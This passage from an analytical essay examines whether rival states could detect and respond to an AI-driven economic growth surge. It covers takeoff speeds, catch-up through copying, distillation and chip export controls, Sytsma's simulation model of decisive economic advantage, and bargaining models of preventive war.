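| Original size | 5.9 years | 1.2 years |
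| Twice the original size | 4.9 years | 2.8 months |
| Five times the original size | 3.6 years | Minus 4.4 months |

A government that waited for national output to double would have less than three months to respond in the hyperbolic case. It would do better to watch early signs such as orders for robot parts or applications for power connections, even though they would cause more false alarms.

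### Leads in time and leads in size

If a leader and its rival follow the same growth path six months apart, and their economies double every T years, the leader's economy is 2^(0.5/T) times as large as the rival's. The factor is 1.01 for a doubling time of 25 years, 1.4 for one year and 64 for one month. The rival still reaches each level six months after the leader, but more growth happens in those six months as the doubling time shortens.

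The same thing happens on the hyperbolic path. When the leader has doubled its output for the first time, a rival six months behind produces two-thirds as much as the leader. By the time the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, the rival's has not quite quadrupled, and the leader produces 26 times as much, even though the rival hasn't slowed down or made a mistake.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world. Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910, and the best warships of 1850 were obsolete ten years later. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead might be enough. If it were 100 times faster, about four months might be enough. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would not speed up to match,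 because people and institutions would still work at human speed. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans.

He later found a mistake in this argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) compares the leader and its rival to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each car relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. A leader that contributes only a small part of the world's progress would therefore find it very hard to keep a three-year lead during a period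 of fast growth.

This correction matters less for factories than for ideas. A rival can read a published method for designing robots, but it still has to build the plants, and it can't use the leader's steel unless the leader sells it. Forethought makes a similar point about size. If growth depends on an economy's own output, the bigger country grows faster and its share of the world economy keeps rising. But countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world just by starting as the largest.

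### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Nick Bostrom asked a similar question about AI itself in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level AI to AI that far exceeds humanity's combined abilities. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, he distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days.

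In a slow takeoff, governments have time to negotiate treaties, train experts and replace methods that fail. A moderate takeoff allows some response, but Bostrom thought people would have to rely on existing systems because there would be no time to build new ones for surveillance or computer security. A fast takeoff might be over before anybody noticed, and nearly everything would depend on earlier preparations.

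Bostrom was writing about intelligence, so his cases don't translate directly into growth rates, but the same basic condition applies. Rivals have warning time only if the period between noticing the change and a decisive lead is longer than their response lag. With a nine-month lag, they have plenty of time in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. A moderate takeoff may or may not leave enough time, since a two-year takeoff leaves them 15 months but a six-month one ends before they can respond.

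Bostrom also gave an example of how a short lead can become decisive. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, and the AI starts to drive most of its own improvement after nine months. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, but its rival's AI doesn't start to drive most of its own improvement until month 15. Bostrom found gaps of one month to five years in six technology races between the Cold War superpowers, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellites, so a six-month lead would not be unusual.

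He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. The reading guide is sceptical and calls the step from human-level AI to explosive growth the most controversial. It also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that faster thought would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon hold it back.

### Bottlenecks

Kelly's objection is stronger for factories than for software. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company growing at the recent rate would have a trillion-dollar stock of computers by around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035. The largest technology companies' investment plans for 2026 did not yet show a slowdown. Epoch AI accepts that robots and AI planners might shorten construction times, though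 it calls this very speculative.

Building a whole economy's factories quickly would also be expensive. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, paying it off in one would make that part of each robot's cost ten times as high. Popular products such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. At that pace, growth during a nine-month lag would be only 30 per cent. Monthly doubling of physical industry would need technology that nobody has designed and that seems unlikely to arrive early in a surge.

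Bottlenecks slow the leader, which lengthens T. But they also lengthen L if the rival's response requires transformers, chip-making machines or a new power station, so they don't always help the rival.

Satellites also give less protection against growth in AI research, because much of it would come from better software, which leaves few traces for them to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI does as much research as people do, its total research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if current trends held. At that rate, it would double about every two and a half months and grow elevenfold during a nine-month lag.

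### Faster analysis and decisions

AI could also shorten the rival's lag. It could compare every new satellite image with the last one, combine the results with shipping data, and draft options for ministers the same day. If it cut the three months of interpretation in the nine-month example to almost nothing, the lag would fall to about six months. The break-even doubling time would fall from 41 days to about 27, and even monthly doubling would leave the rival nearly three weeks of warning. A rival with its own satellites could also avoid the two-month wait for statistics.

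People would still have to believe the analysis and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the problem asymmetric acceleration, because technology speeds up while people and institutions mostly don't. They compare it to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its actual speed, lasting 31 hours and giving Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed the administration would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

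MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly but not to remove this limit. The rival's AI might also be worse than the leader's, which could be producing misleading evidence. A government could save time by deciding in advance how it would respond to particular signs. Sytsma recommends preparing options early because the time to act may be shorter than normal policy cycles. But a government that acts on a prepared plan within days has less time to find out whether the new factories are part of an ordinary boom.

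## Whether early warning lets rivals catch up

A rival that notices a surge early can respond peacefully by copying or buying the leader's technology, pooling resources with other countries, or withholding supplies the leader needs. How much any of these would help depends largely on how quickly technology spreads between countries when growth is very fast, and nobody has seen growth that fast.

### Trading blocs and supplies

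Forethought treats these responses as objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Its analysis is openly speculative and covers only what rivals could achieve without military force.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had the same AI, the other countries could form a trading bloc three times its size, which would outgrow it. The leader avoids being outgrown this way only once it produces more than half of world output.

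If American output doubled every year while other countries' output stayed flat, the American share of world output would rise from a quarter to a half in about 19 months. A response that took nine months would take effect ten months before that point. A bloc of rivals would also need good AI of its own, or a supplier willing to sell it. In Forethought's example, every country gets the technology at the same moment, so the leader has no head start.

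Forethought thinks the leader could produce well over half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would bring its share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. If they acted as one bloc, China would face a rival already past the threshold from the start.

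Rivals may have more leverage as suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone. An American government that broke with the Dutch company ASML, for example, would have to rediscover how to build ASML's machines. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead afterwards, and it might accept the loss if growth soon made up for it. Output would recover in 11 days if it doubled every week, but would take 19 months if it doubled every year, which is more plausible early in a surge. So suppliers can do the most damage at the beginning, when they are least sure that a surge is happening.

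A leader would more likely reduce its dependence on imports gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. Rivals could watch for this in customs data, since the leader's imports of particular parts would fall while its output kept rising. The leader could instead threaten to break off trade in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

Members of a leading bloc might also hesitate, for fear of being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts this fear would restrain a bloc with a shared ideology, and it wouldn't restrain a single country, whose government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

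### Copying the leader's technology

Forethought finds fairly convincing the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. In AI, a hint can be enough to help rivals catch up. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, included a graph showing that its performance rose with more computation, and Forethought thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy robots and chips and take them apart to learn how they work.

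The leader's companies would also spread the technology, because they would want to sell it. AI that can do desk work becomes more valuable when it has workers, machines and raw materials to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI might therefore tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation of robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

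Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Germany might then catch up through ordinary trade, with or without an early warning, while China would have to catch up despite deliberate resistance.

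A country that fell behind might get another chance to catch up much later, once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. But by then the leader might have taken control of resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes. Forethought thinks this could make a temporary lead permanent.

Kokotajlo has long doubted that rivals could keep up by copying, because leaks and spying would still run at human speed while the leader accelerated. His 2019 essay describes a simple model in which each project publishes each discovery or keeps it secret, and can use its own secrets and everything published. The project with the most secrets leads, even if the others together discover far more. He later accepted that this lead shrinks when most progress comes from shared discoveries, so the argument works best for a leader that keeps many of its discoveries secret.

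Britain tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. Kokotajlo's explanation is that a whole economy leaks much more than an AI project does. This helps rivals trying to copy factory technology, because factories have suppliers, customers and repair crews in many places. He expects allied countries to find it harder to share AI research than to run an embargo, because research progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face.

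A rival would copy the leader's technology faster if its own AI did the work. Suppose the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, and a human team needs a year to copy one of its products. In that year, the leader makes a century of progress at the normal rate. If the rival's AI works 20 times faster than the human team, copying takes about 18 days, and the leader makes only five years of progress in that time. This is far better for the rival, but the copy may still be obsolete. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore most convincing if only one country has very capable AI, and much less convincing if the rival's AI is a few months behind.

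### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma's RAND study models this disagreement mathematically. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which the leader's advantages reinforce each other, so that the gap keeps growing and no policy open to the rival can restore the balance in time. Under this definition, even a large lead is not decisive unless the gap keeps growing.

The model follows two economies and the gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how much of it they put to work, and the hardware gap covers chips, data centres and energy. In half of the simulations Sytsma also tracked a gap in ordinary capital, and in the other half he let capital adjust at once. He measured each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies, so zero means parity. Leaving out the leader's initial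 head start, the gaps change like this:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink on its own. If λ is negative, the gap closes as the rival copies and invests, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. The other numbers link the gaps. β is how much an economy learns from using AI widely, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much of an income advantage goes into hardware. The hardware penalty applies when the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

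These links allow a lead to grow even if technology leaks to the rival. Wider use produces data that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel, and when hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, it overcomes copying if:

β × ρ > λx × λz

In one of his illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and the two λs are each −0.2, so the left side is 0.81 and the right side only 0.04. When hardware is scarce, a different loop takes over, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and power stations, runs more AI, learns more and earns more. Scarce hardware slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because the rival can't afford to build as much. If the leader earned a hundred times as much as the rival and spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the rival's whole output every year.

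Sytsma didn't know the true values of these numbers, so he used a Monte Carlo method, running 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random. Each simulation covered 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the rival's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the rival every year for 20 years to reach that ratio.

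About half of the runs reached that gap. The share was 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slowly adjusting capital, and 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast capital. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start hardly changed that proportion. A longer head start therefore mostly made a growing gap widen faster, and seldom determined whether the gap would grow.

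Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. According to Sytsma's own summary of the study, the median time to reach that gap was about ten years with an explosion, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without one.

The proportion of runs that ended in dominance is weak evidence of how likely dominance is, because Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, should therefore have included an intelligence explosion by assumption. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore expect a hundredfold gap to be rare, and the simulations can't show how likely an explosion is.

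The value of λx also depends on how much rivals can copy, which is disputed. Sytsma calculated the top of its range by starting from recent progress in AI software and supposing that automated research would make it four times as fast. He assumed that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives leaks and imitation. Nobody has measured that last fraction. Kokotajlo would presumably put it much higher, and Forethought might put it lower unless the leader worked hard to stop copying.

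### Acting at a fivefold gap

Sytsma then asked what a rival could still do once the leader's income had reached five times its own. He took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the point where the gap reached fivefold, and changed some of the numbers for the rest of the 20 years.

In "full-stack denial", the rival tries to slow both the leader's AI research and its construction, for example by restricting advanced chips and data centre supplies. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

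| Policy at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak full-stack denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium full-stack denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs where strong denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one.

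The assumptions explain much of this contrast. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. In runs with an intelligence explosion, λx averages about 0.25 before any selection, so three-quarters of the self-reinforcement would typically remain under the policy. Without an explosion, the gap depends on the links between technology, hardware and income, several of which denial weakens at once. The 92.8 per cent figure also comes from only about 80 runs, of which about six still ended in a hundredfold gap, while the 11.5 per cent figure comes from more than 1,900.

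With an intelligence explosion, strong denial averted a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if the rival started early, but the success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early generally works better than strong action taken late. Without an explosion, though, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, so a rival had some time to check its evidence before acting.

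A fivefold income gap would be hard to miss, but a rival could notice the surge much earlier from permits, power lines and building sites. This is the strongest reason in the model for monitoring them. But even rivals that started early failed to catch up about three times out of four if there was an intelligence explosion.

These policies also don't fit the idea of catching up well, because they slow the leader and are available only to a rival that controls something the leader needs. The United States and its allies could restrict China's access to advanced chips, since they control most of the supply chain. China could withhold rare-earth magnets from the United States, but it could hardly cut off American supplies of advanced chips without using force against Taiwan.

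Sytsma lists many other simplifications. He found no evidence on how strong the links between technology and deployment are, so he tried every value from zero to one. His model has one kind of product, AI that can replace any worker, and no ordinary trade between the two economies. It also leaves out alliances and war, and he assumes that people keep control of their AI.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that a rival does not try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if catch-up efforts grew with the gap, fewer leads would keep widening, and some would level off at a very large but finite size. The simulations therefore don't test whether a visible lead provokes a bigger effort, but recent competition in AI gives some evidence on it.

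### Following published models

Chinese developers' published models have stayed fairly close in quality to American ones. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are now Chinese, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own computers.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal score to the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. After each release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December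 it was 93 days.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before releasing the weights. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points at that launch, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and another Epoch AI estimate is three months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months and calls it remarkable that the lag has stayed so stable, given that the developers of open models have far smaller budgets.

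OpenAI's lead used to be larger. SemiAnalysis scored early models on a combined scale, giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7 points and Meta's Llama 2, the open model of the time, 39.9. By December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had roughly matched it.

A rival can follow a published lead within months, but it's less clear that the lead provoked the rival's effort. American companies that release open-weight models show similar lags on Raschka's measure, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. Amazon isn't responding to a national security threat, and ordinary commercial competition could also explain much of what the Chinese companies do.

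These developers are also following finished products, which is easier than responding to a new power station. A leader could stop releasing products for them to follow. Kokotajlo predicted that the top AI companies would at some point "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves, living on money from investors or a government. That had not happened by late 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released four leading models in two months. But Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and his measure would miss a growing gap between private and public models.

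### Distillation and revenue

When a leading developer sells access to its model, rivals can catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on the stronger model's outputs. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes a series of accusations of distillation from American security agencies and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, along with OpenAI's first public report on its measures against it. Chinese developers released little of note for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and many people took this as proof that those developers had depended on distillation.

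Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. 佘, who plainly sides with the Chinese developers, sees a strong model released despite those defences as a counterexample to the claim that they owe everything to distillation. Moonshot attributes the progress of the earlier Kimi K3 to its own designs. One release can't settle whether 佘 is right, because Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences improved or found a way around them, and it could have combined distillation with original work. If distillation did contribute, that would show that a rival can exploit a leader's progress while the leader sells access to its models, but distillation would help the rival much less if the leader stopped selling access.

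Falling behind in sales could matter more in the long run. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. It also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Both processes are early, small-scale versions of the loops in Sytsma's model and would favour whoever has the most customers.

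### Chips and technology restrictions

Early warning has helped rivals much less in hardware. American companies have built their data centres in the open for years, yet Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, at Horinger, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Chinese companies noticed the American lead, but export controls kept them from buying enough advanced chips, and Huawei could not make enough to replace them.

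Some Chinese companies rented the chips abroad instead. American controls restricted shipments to China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips over the internet in a data centre in another country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls this way (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This requirement applies worldwide, including to chips that a data centre already owns and later transfers to such a use. Existing providers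 have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter reports the transaction.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power, across one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw less than a megawatt. Satellites can reliably detect ordinary data centres only above about 10,000 such chips, so enforcement will have to depend on customer records and what exporters know about their buyers.

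In December 2026 it was too early to tell whether the rule would widen the gap, but its timing shows that a leader can be slow to protect its lead. The United States began restricting advanced chips in October 2022 and took four more years to close the rental route. The new rule also formally removed a control on exporting AI model weights, which the government had introduced in January 2025 and decided that May not to enforce. This response fell short of the well-coordinated effort that Forethought thinks a leader would need.

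Renting chips abroad is better evidence that Chinese companies are determined to catch up than the lag in published models, because they went to some trouble to get around restrictions. But they were reacting to those restrictions at least as much as to the size of the American lead. China has also proposed its own export controls on AI technology. The proposal isn't an attempt to catch up, but it suggests that Beijing believes Chinese companies now have technology worth copying.

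None of these cases tests whether a rival could catch up with an industrial surge, which would require it to build factories and power stations at something like the leader's pace. China might lead such a surge, leaving the United States to catch up. Sytsma points out that China has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, which could give it an advantage even without the best AI models. The United States could then see the factories going up and still struggle to match them. In the 2010s, new chip plants took much longer to build in the United States than in China.

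## Why a visible shift in power can lead to war

A rival that cannot catch up could still try to make a deal. Both governments could see the growth coming, and the leader would soon be able to offer generous terms. War would destroy part of what they were disputing, so some agreement should leave both better off than fighting. But they may still fail to reach one, even if neither government misjudges anything.

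### War as a failed bargain

Since the mid-1990s, scholars have increasingly treated war as a failure of bargaining, whereas they used to assume that states fight because they want victory. Fearon (1995) gave the bargaining view much of its present form in *Rationalist explanations for war*. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

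Fearon's argument starts with two states that disagree about something they can divide, such as territory. Either can go to war, but the outcome is uncertain and both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. The rival can expect 50 from fighting and the leader 30. Any division that gives the rival between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

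Fearon concluded that essentially two things can stop rational states from finding such a division. One is private information. A government knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve, and it may exaggerate them to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem, which arises because no court or police force can hold a government to an agreement.

Of Fearon's two explanations for war, the commitment problem is the harder one for a country in an AI growth surge to deal with. As *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out, both sides would prefer a guarantee of restraint to a costly war, but they know the guarantee would be worthless later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on superintelligence, applies both explanations to a race between states and also finds the commitment problem more dangerous.

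### The condition for war

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war in this way. He assumed that both sides know everything relevant, so neither bluffing nor error could explain the result. In such models, the rival is the declining state, although it may be declining only relative to the leader.

The two sides divide a "pie" of benefits worth 1 in each period. Both value a benefit that arrives one period later at δ times its value today. This discount factor is between 0 and 1, and it makes the whole future stream of pies worth 1/(1 − δ). If they fight in period t, the rival wins with probability p(t), and the winner keeps every pie from then on. War costs the rival c_D and the leader c_R, once. Fighting now is therefore worth this much to the rival:

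p(t)/(1 − δ) − c_D

If the rival waits, the leader can fight in the next period with better odds. From then on, the leader will not accept less than it could get by fighting:

(1 − p(t+1))/(1 − δ) − c_R

The best bargain the rival can hope for is all of today's pie plus whatever the leader can't secure for itself later:

1 + δ × [p(t+1)/(1 − δ) + c_R]

The leader could promise more, but it would have no reason to keep that promise. The rival prefers war if fighting is worth more than this bargain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for war:

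p(t) − δp(t+1) > (1 − δ)(1 + c_D + δc_R)

In Powell's own, more general version, war follows when power shifts more in one period than the two sides would together save by not fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and war would make each side lose 1, a tenth of the total value of all the future pies. The right side of the condition is then 0.29. If the rival's chance of victory falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in one period, the left side is 0.6 − 0.27 = 0.33, which is more than 0.29, so the rival goes to war. If the same fall takes two periods and passes through 0.45, the left side is 0.195 in the first period and 0.18 in the second. Both are less than 0.29, so a bargain is still possible.

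The slower fall helps because the rival can collect the whole pie for two periods before the leader becomes strong. Fighting at the start is worth 5 to the rival in both cases, while the best bargain is worth 4.6 if the fall is sudden and 5.14 if it takes two periods. The bargain beats fighting by only 0.14 in the slower case, so the leader would have to give up nearly everything for two periods to keep the peace. The calculation assumes that the leader will later settle for no more than it could get by fighting. If the rival expected the leader to demand the best terms it could get once it was strong, it would go to war in the slower case too.

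A series of small shifts can also cause a war, even if no single shift would. Krainin (2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts can lead to preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. The last row of the table extends the slower fall by one period.

| Rival's chance of victory | Highest value of p(t) − δp(t+1) | Rival's best bargain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 0.33 | 4.6 | War |
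| 0.6, 0.45, then 0.3 | 0.195 | 5.14 | Bargain possible |
| 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, then 0.15 | 0.195 | 4.53 | War |

No single step in the last row is close to 0.29, but the rival can see where the series ends, so it prefers to fight at the start.

A steady growth surge would closely resemble that row. Suppose a period is a year, and each side's chance of victory equals its share of their combined output. The rival starts with 60 per cent of that output and doesn't grow, while the leader's output doubles every year. The rival's chance of victory then falls to 0.43, 0.27 and 0.16 over three years, and war is its best choice at the outset. If the leader's output doubled every two years instead, a bargain would still be possible. The growth rate at which war becomes the rival's best choice also depends on the war costs and the discount factor, and nobody knows how output would translate into a chance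 of victory.

A shift in power can matter even if the leader doesn't overtake its rival. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that even a limited shift can weaken a state's bargaining position enough to trigger military action. But scholars have found the theory hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a test requires a measure of how strong political leaders expected their adversaries to become, while the available data mostly record how strong those adversaries already were.

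### Growing stakes and nuclear weapons

In these examples the pie never grows, but a surge would make many of the things countries want more plentiful. Suppose the rival's chance of victory suddenly falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and, unless there is a war, the pie doubles at the same time. The best bargain is then worth 7.3 to the rival, while fighting is still worth only 5, so the rival does better by accepting a smaller share of the larger pie.

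That result depends on war preventing the growth. If the winner could take over the surge and keep the larger pie, fighting would be worth 10.4 to the rival. Capturing robot factories and skilled staff intact seems much harder than bombing them, so war would more often prevent the growth than hand it to the winner. Growth would also leave some disputes unchanged, because it would give both countries more goods to share but no more of a disputed island or influence over a neighbour.

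The cost of war matters just as much. With a one-off cost, very patient states would fight over almost any shift, because the cost is tiny compared with an endless stream of pies. Powell also considers a war that permanently destroys a fraction d of each pie. If the rising state's chance of victory increases once, by Δ, patient states go to war when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the pie, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough to lead to war. If it destroys a third, the increase must exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough. On this version of the theory, a rival that expected a full nuclear war would not start one to stop a growth surge.

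Fearon now doubts that AI-driven growth would give the leader much power over a nuclear-armed rival. His chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, uses North Korea as an example. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far stronger countries. The leader can't safely conquer a rival that can still destroy several of its cities, however many drones the leader builds. The fall in p that the model depends on might therefore never happen where the rival's survival is at stake.

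Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the dispute. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. An industrial lead would still help in fights over less important territory. Fearon doesn't claim that war between nuclear powers is impossible.

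This reassurance has two weak points. First, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that governments act on what they believe. A rival that feared the leader would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces might attack even if that fear was mistaken. Second, a rival might choose sabotage or a limited strike, hoping it would not escalate. This is more worrying than a deliberate decision to start a nuclear war, because the rival would expect to lose little and gain a lot. However, Burdette and Demelash judge even preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms.

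Powell points out that many models leave out the cost of the weapons needed to keep the peace. A rival may be able to deter a growing leader only by spending more on its forces every year. If that would cost more over the long run than trying to remove the threat, the rival might prefer to fight, even if it could deter an attack by continuing to spend.

### Is growth a choice?

In his derivation, Powell assumes that power will shift whatever the two sides do. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments, which governments choose to make. If a rival can see that choice perfectly, it can threaten war before the buildup changes the balance of power. The rising state then has no reason to begin the buildup, and peace lasts.

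The danger comes from buildups that a rival might miss. A rising state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once its rival can no longer stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme.

Suppose a rising state would gain 3 units if its secret programme succeeded and lose 6 if its rival discovered the programme in time and attacked. The programme is then worth trying only if the chance of discovery is below one in three, so imperfect surveillance could deter it.

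The rival has a harder problem when it finds nothing. If it initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a programme, and its surveillance would detect a programme half the time, finding nothing would lower that chance only to one in three. If it attacked on those odds, the target would be innocent two times out of three. Surveillance that would detect a programme nine times out of ten would lower the remaining chance to 9 per cent.

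Factories and power stations are much easier to detect than most weapons programmes, so this theory seems to fit an industrial surge well. But the leader also has to be able to give up whatever its rival objects to. A government can cancel a missile programme that costs 1 per cent of its output and lose little else. Cancelling a growth surge would mean giving up most of its future income. If output doubles every year, even a one-year pause leaves the economy half as large as it would have been. Governments can slow growth, for example by refusing permits for power stations or robot factories, so the surge is partly a choice. But slowing it would hurt many companies, investors and voters, and the threat of war would have to outweigh their losses.

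A rival might instead accept the growth and threaten war only if the leader turned it into weapons. There is some precedent for tolerating a country's growth. Political Violence at a Glance cites Japan and Germany in the 1980s as countries whose economic success caused no military alarm because they did not arm. But both were American allies, and neither was growing nearly as fast as an economy that doubles every year.

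This compromise depends on how long it takes to convert factories to military use. Suppose a leader could switch its vehicle plants to drones in three months, while its rival needed nine months to respond. Even if the rival began responding as soon as the conversion started, the leader could have been producing drones for six months before the response was ready. The rival would then have reason to object to the vehicle plants themselves, even if they had only made civilian vehicles. If conversion took two years, the rival could wait for evidence of weapons. AI-directed factories might be unusually quick to convert, which would make a policy of tolerating growth but not arms harder to maintain.

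### Bargaining over power itself

A leader that won't stop growing could still give up part of its advantage. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would let its rival become desperate when it could hand over some of its future strength now. Most earlier models let states bargain only over the goods in dispute. He lets them also bargain over the military capabilities that determine who would win a war, and finds that war never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift would otherwise be. A transfer can prevent a war that a promise would not, because it leaves the leader weaker and with less to gain from going back on the deal.

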